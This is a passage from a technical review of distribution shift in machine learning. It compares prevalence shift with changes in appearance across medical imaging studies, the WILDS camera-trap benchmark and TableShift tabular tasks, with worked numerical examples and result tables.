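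Some studies correct for prevalence only to make reported results comparable, without changing any decision about a patient. *RMS*, which describes a system for monitoring breathing in intensive care, tested models from one hospital on records from another and rescaled the number of false positives to account for the difference in prevalence.

Whether prevalence correction suits a task also depends on where the labels come from. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, distinguish labels that describe a cause of the image from labels that people assign by looking at it. A biopsy result for skin cancer describes the disease that causes the lesion's appearance, so label shift is a plausible assumption. A dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" is a response to the image. If dermatologists at another hospital use that word more readily, the share of lesions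 labelled suspicious rises without any change in disease, and the class now contains different images.

Castro and colleagues also describe how image acquisition and patient population can change together. A research group might train a model on high-resolution brain scans of mostly older patients, and a hospital might then use it on scans of younger patients from ordinary scanners. Age affects both brain size and how often different tumours occur.

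### Telling the two changes apart

Alignment and prevalence correction make opposite assumptions, so a hospital needs to know which change has occurred. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that classifies a change as prevalence shift, covariate shift or both, without labels from the target data.

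They call a change of scanner or patient population covariate shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a survey, instead classifies scanner differences as conditional shift, a change in $p(x|y)$. By that definition, the mixed shifts in this experiment are relaxed label shift.

Roschewitz and colleagues created the mixed shifts by resampling archived images according to both class and scanner, hospital or sex. The retinal data combine collections from the United States, India and France, and include high-quality scans and phone pictures.

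| Images and task | Reference data | Mixed shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 51% women, 4% ill | 25% or 100% women, 15% ill |
| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 42% from a Phillips scanner, 4% ill | 75% from that scanner, 15% or 25% ill |
| Mammograms, four classes of breast density | 79% from the main scanner; densities 7%, 37%, 47%, 7% | 55% or 33% from that scanner; densities 0%, 50%, 50%, 0% |
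| Retinal images, diabetic eye disease | 87% from the largest collection, 78% ill | 60% or 65% from that collection, 50% ill |

The method compares the target with a labelled reference set in five steps:

1. It compares the classifier's output probabilities for each class. It also compares image features from a second network, which has learned from ordinary photographs without labels. If neither comparison finds a significant difference, it reports no shift.
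2. If there is a difference, it estimates the target's class proportions with CPMCN, an estimator designed for label shift.
3. It resamples the reference set to match these proportions.
4. It compares the image features again. If they no longer differ, it reports prevalence shift.
5. If they still differ, it compares the output probabilities again. If these differed before the resampling but no longer do, it reports mixed shift. Otherwise it reports covariate shift alone.

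The first step uses two comparisons because each misses changes that the other detects. With 1,000 chest X-rays from the Spanish dataset PadChest, comparing outputs detected every prevalence shift but only 75% of scanner changes and 5% of changes in the proportion of women. Comparing features detected every scanner change and every change in the proportion of women, but only 65% of prevalence shifts.

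The longer preprint, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support root cause analysis* (2024), includes a second set of chest X-rays, RSNA Pneumonia. With 1,000 test images, the method recognised 95% of pure prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed shifts.

| Mixed shift | Identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Retinal images, collection and prevalence | 100% |
| RSNA chest X-rays, sex and prevalence | 97% |
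| Mammograms, scanner and density | 79% |
| PadChest chest X-rays, scanner and prevalence | 77% |
| PadChest chest X-rays, sex and prevalence | 75% |

Each condition had 200 test sets, but all came from the same archive as their reference data. The percentages therefore measure how often the method errs on new samples from these archives, and its accuracy at a new hospital could be lower.

### How mixed shift affects the estimated prevalence

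In an appendix to the preprint, Roschewitz and colleagues tested the effect of using CPMCN's estimate to correct a pneumonia classifier trained on PadChest.

| Change in the target | Result of the correction |
|---|---|
| Prevalence rises from 3% to 20% | Estimated prevalence matches the true value; calibration restored |
| Share of Phillips scans rises from 40% to 90% | Calibration much worse than without correction |
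| Both | Calibration not restored |

At PadChest's prevalence of 3%, the prevalence estimate is especially sensitive to false positives. Suppose $t - f = 0.65$ and the new mix of scanners raises the false-positive rate by five percentage points while prevalence stays the same. The estimate rises from 3% to about 10.5%, and reweighting then multiplies every patient's predicted odds of pneumonia by almost four.

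An error in the estimate can also cause the method to identify the wrong type of shift. In the earlier example with cloudier lungs, the scanner raises the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.2 while the true-positive rate stays at 0.9, so the corrected count gives a prevalence of 21% when the true value is 10%. If 10% of the reference patients are also ill, the method resamples them so that 21% are ill, and the classifier then flags 27% of each group. Because the outputs match, the method reports a mixed shift, although only the scanner has changed.

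If prevalence also rises to 20%, the classifier flags 34% of patients and the method estimates prevalence at 30%. The outputs match again after resampling. This time the method correctly reports a mixed shift, but its prevalence estimate is ten percentage points too high.

Real classifiers give many different output values, which sometimes reveal the problem. With the new scanner, the classifier might give many healthy patients an output of 0.4, a value that was rare for both classes before. No mixture of the old outputs can then match the new ones, and the method correctly reports covariate shift alone. But if prevalence had changed as well, the outputs would still not match, and the method would wrongly give the same answer, because the last comparison tests whether label shift alone could explain the outputs, not whether prevalence has changed.

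The method should therefore recognise mixed shifts best when the change in appearance hardly affects the classifier's outputs, which is also when a label shift estimate is most reliable. The change in the proportion of women is such a case, since comparing outputs almost never detected it. But the method recognised only 75% of the mixed shifts involving sex in PadChest, so there must be other sources of error.

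The experiments also change the scanner less than a hospital does when it replaces its only machine. In the PadChest condition, the share of Phillips scans rises from 42% to 75%, so the classifier has already been trained on scans from both scanners. If its false-positive rate is ten points higher on one of them, the overall rate changes by only $0.33 \times 10 = 3.3$ points. At a hospital that replaces its only scanner, the full ten points would affect the estimate. González and colleagues found a similar difference in product reviews, where estimation errors grew sharply once the source and target shared no categories.

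A reviewer objected that the paper's experiments did not test any correction after identifying the shift. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that the choice of correction depends on the type of shift, because alignment fails when prevalence changes and label shift correction can do great harm when appearance changes. By the same reasoning, a hospital with a mixed shift cannot rely on either correction alone, and the paper does not test a combination.

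### Archived images and deployed systems

All the evidence above on scanners and shift identification comes from archived data. The breast screening study also simulated a hospital's gradual replacement of a scanner and a manufacturer's update to the image software by reordering or sharpening old images. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) likewise used a retrospective simulation to test three ways of detecting shifts.

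Comparisons between hospitals are more realistic because nobody chooses how prevalence and appearance change together. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* tested models at three sites and found that they performed worse outside the original site, Duke. The test cases were malignant in 36 of 78 cases at Duke, 27 of 103 at Emory, and 447 of 449 in data from iCAD. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, while iCAD's were older.

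A correction is hard to evaluate on the iCAD data because only two of the masses are benign. A model that calls every mass malignant is right in 99.6% of cases. The measured false-positive rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to show whether the site has changed it.

Every study included in the systematic review *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* was retrospective, and none reported on a system in clinical use. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) describes a competition to detect early cancer in the oesophagus and lists prevalence shift among the problems that common development workflows still handle poorly.

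Hospitals monitor some systems in routine use. *State of the AI* describes a radiology department that introduces its own algorithms gradually, has volunteer radiologists test them in their daily work and makes a monitoring plan for each one. Researchers could test prevalence correction directly in this kind of setting, but no one appears to have done so. They would have to estimate prevalence from unlabelled outputs before and after a scanner change, record the corrected decisions, and compare the estimates and decisions with diagnoses confirmed later.

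A random sample of confirmed diagnoses would also give the hospital a prevalence estimate that does not depend on the scanner. At a prevalence of 10%, a sample of 300 patients gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points, far smaller than the 11-point error in the example with cloudier lungs. In breast cancer screening, where about 2% of images show cancer, the same sample size would give a standard error of 0.8 points if each patient contributed one image. That is too large to distinguish 2% from 3% reliably. Biopsy results can also take weeks to arrive.

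## Datasets in which both changes occurred without simulation

Researchers monitor wildlife with camera traps, which take a photograph when an animal sets them off. The background, lighting and camera angle differ from one location to the next, and so does the mix of animals. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, includes a dataset of such photographs called iWildCam. It contains 203,029 images from 323 traps, sorted into 182 classes. About a third of the images show no animal, and these form their own class.

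### New camera traps

Koh and colleagues trained a classifier on images from 243 camera traps and tested it on images from 48 others. Its accuracy was 75.7% on new images from the training traps and 71.6% on images from the other traps. Their main score, macro F1, fell much further, from 47.0 to 31.0. For each class, F1 combines the true-positive rate with precision, the share of predictions of that class that are correct. Macro F1 averages F1 over classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

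Neither score shows which change caused the loss. F1 is calculated partly from precision, which depends on class proportions, so it can fall even if no class changes in appearance. For example, a classifier with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 for a class has an F1 of 0.90 if that class makes up half of the images and 0.64 if it makes up a tenth.

Whether the results are better on the test traps or on a validation set of 32 further traps depends on the score. Accuracy was lower on the validation traps (62.7%, against 71.6% on the test traps), but macro F1 was higher, at 37.4. Koh and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy partly to a smaller share of empty images, and note that some species appear in only one of the two sets.

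They also report that each trap has its own class proportions, but publish these only as a chart for each group of traps, and pooling dozens of traps hides most of the differences between them. Even with a table for every trap, the distances would be hard to interpret, because the median trap has only 194 images for 182 possible classes. One trap has a single image, so its observed proportions put everything in one class and are at an $\ell_1$ distance of at least 1.3 from the overall proportions, whatever animals live nearby.

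Giving every class equal weight in training lowered macro F1 on the test traps from 31.0 to 26.2 and accuracy from 71.6% to 68.8%. Koh and colleagues did not try reweighting with estimated target proportions, which is a different method.

Their tissue-image dataset, Camelyon17, isolates the change in class appearance. They balanced the two classes in every split, which removed any natural difference between hospitals in the share of tumours. Accuracy still fell from 93.2% at the training hospitals to 70.3% at a new one, so a change in class proportions cannot explain the drop. They chose that hospital because its images looked the most distinctive, so the drop at a typical new hospital might be smaller.

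### Unlabelled images from real sites

A year later, *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets and tested methods that use them. The table gives results on new sites for the three image classification datasets. The FMoW score is the classifier's accuracy in the world region where it does worst. All methods, including the source-only classifier, used randomly altered training images.

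| Method | iWildCam, macro F1 | FMoW, worst region (%) | Camelyon17, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 32.2 | 34.8 | 82.0 |
| CORAL | 27.9 | 34.1 | 77.9 |
| DANN | 31.9 | 34.6 | 68.4 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 30.3 | 33.7 | 67.7 |
| FixMatch | 31.0 | 32.1 | 71.0 |
| Noisy Student | 32.1 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| SwAV | 29.0 | 36.3 | 91.4 |

No method beat the source-only classifier on iWildCam, but Noisy Student and SwAV beat it on the other two datasets. SwAV is a self-supervised method, a type that RLSbench left out. It first learns from unlabelled images by putting altered copies of the same image into the same cluster, then trains on the labelled source data.

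The iWildCam test was harder in one respect, because its 819,120 unlabelled images came from 3,215 additional traps rather than the test traps. The other two datasets had unlabelled images from the target itself. On iWildCam, a method could learn what camera-trap images look like in general, but it could not adapt to the backgrounds or species mix of the test traps. Macro F1 rose to 44.0 when Sagawa and colleagues trained on the additional images with their true labels, which shows that the images did contain useful information.

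FixMatch had the highest average on images in RLSbench but lost to the source-only classifier on all three datasets here. A faulty implementation is unlikely, because the same code beat source-only training when the shift was from photographs to sketches. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that FixMatch's constantly changing labels are harmful, because Noisy Student, which keeps its labels fixed for a whole round, did better. RLSbench also includes many datasets in which the style, the subtype or the image quality changes, which may have raised FixMatch's average there. The two benchmarks also differ in scoring and tuning. Sagawa and colleagues used labelled images from a separate group of sites to choose settings, which RLSbench did not allow.

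### Changed class proportions and lost accuracy in tables

Tabular data make changes in class proportions easier to measure, because many tasks have two classes and thousands of examples. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) assembles 15 such tasks from surveys, hospital records, schools and lenders. In one, a classifier learns from people without disabilities to predict who has public health insurance, and is then tested on people with disabilities. The share with public insurance rises from 22.4% in the first group to 63.6% in the second.

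Across the tasks and the 19 methods tested, the loss of accuracy had a correlation of about 0.7 with the squared change in the share of positives. Some of this correlation is bound to occur, because if a classifier labels everyone negative, its accuracy falls by exactly as much as the share of negatives does, however the features change.

The published numbers allow a stricter check on what changed proportions can explain. Under label shift the true-positive rate $t$ and the false-positive rate $f$ stay fixed. If the share of positives goes from $p$ to $p'$, accuracy changes by

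$$(p'-p)\,(t+f-1).$$

Accuracy on the source limits the possible values of $t$ and $f$, and so sets a maximum for the loss. The last column below gives this maximum for XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. All columns except the first two are in percent or percentage points.

| Task | $\ell_1$ distance | Positives, source → target | Accuracy, source → target | Loss | Largest loss under label shift |
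|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public health insurance | 0.82 | 22.4 → 63.6 | 80.5 → 66.1 | 14.4 | 35.9 |
| Home-equity loans | 0.63 | 25.5 → 56.9 | 74.5 → 43.1 | 31.4 | 31.4 |
| Correct answers at new schools | 0.52 | 69.5 → 43.7 | 93.0 → 59.1 | 33.9 | 5.9 |
| Low college completion | 0.37 | 12.7 → 31.1 | 94.2 → 83.0 | 11.2 | 8.4 |
| Hypertension | 0.36 | 40.2 → 58.4 | 67.1 → 58.8 | 8.3 | 14.9 |
| Income | 0.15 | 32.1 → 39.8 | 82.1 → 79.2 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
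| Sepsis | 0.13 | 1.2 → 7.5 | 98.8 → 92.5 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

At new schools, changed proportions explain at most 6 of the 34 points, so the classifier's error rates must have changed a great deal. On the loan and sepsis tasks, XGBoost has the same accuracies as a classifier that labels everyone negative. Changed proportions therefore account for the whole loss on these tasks, and we cannot tell from the results whether the applicants or patients in each class also changed. For insurance, hypertension and income, label shift could explain the loss, but the error rates could also have changed in two ways that cancelled each other. Separate error rates for the two classes would settle this, but the published tables give only overall accuracy.

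Gardner and colleagues also report that source accuracy and the change in class proportions together explain 99% of the variance in target accuracy. This overstates how well the two predict differences in target accuracy between tasks. For XGBoost, a regression on the published numbers gives 99% without an intercept, because variation is then measured from zero. With an intercept, variation is measured from the average across tasks, and the figure is about 77%.

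Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between lost accuracy and their measures of covariate shift or of changes in $p(y|x)$, but these measures are too crude to rule one out. The measure for $p(y|x)$ compares a neural network's activations on source and target inputs without using the target labels, so it cannot detect a changed label for the same input. Both measures are more than a thousand times larger on two intensive-care tasks than on any other task. Gardner and colleagues describe the measures as approximate and these findings as exploratory.

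Methods designed to withstand changed class proportions did not eliminate the drops in accuracy, and often lowered accuracy on both source and target. One of them, which trains to reduce the loss on the worst-performing class, reached 36.4% on the insurance target, the same accuracy as labelling everyone uninsured. CatBoost, an ordinary tree-based method, reached 69.0%. The worst-class method did not use unlabelled target data, so its result is not evidence against estimating the new proportions and reweighting.

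### Changes in the relation between features and label

Another way to divide up a loss is between changed features and a changed relation between features and label. For example, a job with the same hours may pay more in one US state than in another. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) introduces a method for this, DISDE. Let $R_s(x)$ and $R_t(x)$ be the classifier's expected loss on input $x$ under the source's and the target's labels, and let $c$ be a distribution of inputs that are common in both. The increase in loss is then

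$$\big(\mathbb{E}_c[R_s]-\mathbb{E}_s[R_s]\big) + \mathbb{E}_c[R_t-R_s] + \big(\mathbb{E}_t[R_t]-\mathbb{E}_c[R_t]\big).$$

DISDE's first term grows if difficult but familiar inputs become more common. The second measures how the relation between features and label changed, and the third covers inputs that were rare or absent in the source. Computing the terms requires labelled target data, so DISDE is for diagnosis after the fact.

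DISDE does not separate label shift from relaxed label shift. A fall in prevalence alone lowers the chance that a flagged patient is ill. DISDE would count this in its second term, as a changed relation between features and label, although both classes look the same as before. A large second term is therefore compatible with pure label shift, in which reweighting works.

The American census data used in RLSbench and TableShift can provide thousands of natural shifts. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) uses 7,650 across three tasks: predicting income, moving house and public insurance. This matches the number of ordered pairs of 51 regions, counted once for each task. The paper focuses on changes in $p(y|x)$, for which the source data may offer little guidance. It converts each record into text for a language model, partly so that general knowledge about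 a place can make up for variables missing from the table.

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses the software package WhyShift to apply DISDE to a network pretrained on tabular data. It reports balanced accuracy, also called per-class accuracy, on nine shifted datasets. A fixed classifier keeps the same balanced accuracy under pure label shift, so a fall in this score, unlike a fall in ordinary accuracy, points to changed error rates within the classes.

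### Natural and simulated severity

TableShift's class proportions make it possible to compare real changes with the Dirichlet draws in RLSbench. For public health insurance, the $\ell_1$ distance is

$$|0.636-0.224| + |0.364-0.776| = 0.824.$$

The median distance across the 15 tasks is 0.13. The distance is below 0.16 in ten tasks and between 0.36 and 0.82 in the other five. The next table gives the average distance that the simulation produces in an originally balanced two-class target, under both interpretations of $\alpha$.

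| $\alpha$ | Average $\ell_1$ distance, printed formula | Average $\ell_1$ distance, $\alpha$ multiplied by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

Most of the natural changes are smaller than the average draw at the mildest simulated level. This comparison depends somewhat on how common the class is. If positives make up 10% of the original target, the average distance at $\alpha = 10$ is 0.14 under the printed formula, close to the natural median. The severe levels are not unrealistic on average, since the distance for the insurance task exceeds 0.76. But about half of the draws at $\alpha = 0.5$ give one class more than 95% of an originally balanced target, a distance above 0.9, and none of the 15 tasks changed that much.

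Typical changes may be even smaller, because Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks in which accuracy fell. Where no split was obvious, they held out each value of a variable in turn and chose the one with the largest drop in accuracy. Splitting the sepsis records by hospital caused no drop, so they split them by length of stay instead. Koh and colleagues also selected for large drops in performance, and they list several natural shifts that caused little or none. Neither collection can therefore show how often moving to a new site reduces performance. Unlike simulations that resample randomly within classes, both collections preserve the way changes occur together.

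These distances also describe only two-class tables. Camera traps, with their many species and local habits, may differ from one another much more.

### Prior estimators on unaltered data

Koh and colleagues mentioned BBSE, RLLS and MLLS as a possible extension of their benchmark but did not run them. Sagawa and colleagues did not include them, and Gardner and colleagues assumed that no unlabelled target data were available. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tests iWildCam both as collected and with an added Dirichlet change in class proportions. It is about conformal prediction rather than estimating class proportions. Conformal prediction outputs a set of classes meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability.

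Two experiments described earlier come closer to testing both changes without simulation. In RLSbench, the later census years in Retiring Adults are natural shifts at the level "None". Reweighting made no significant difference to several adapted classifiers at that level, but the dataset averages for the source-only classifier combine that level with four simulated ones. The star-rating task in LeQua 2024 used reviews of real products. Output averaging beat MLLS on that task, but its advantage depended on how the samples were weighted.

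TableShift would be the easiest place to continue. Its code is public, most of its targets have thousands of records, and the possible gain is sometimes large. On the loan task, someone who knew only that positives had become the majority could label everyone positive and score 56.9%, 13.8 points more than XGBoost. The corrected count could not detect that change if XGBoost labels every applicant negative, because the formula divides by the difference between its true- and false-positive rates, which would both be zero. MLLS might still work, because XGBoost's predicted probabilities can vary even when its decisions are all the same.

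Estimating proportions for a single camera trap would be much harder. A confusion matrix for 182 classes has 33,124 entries, but there are only 7,314 held-out images from the training traps, an average of about 40 per class, and many species have far fewer. Grouping the species into a few broad classes would make the estimates more stable, but the mix of species within each group would differ from trap to trap, as in the plankton example.
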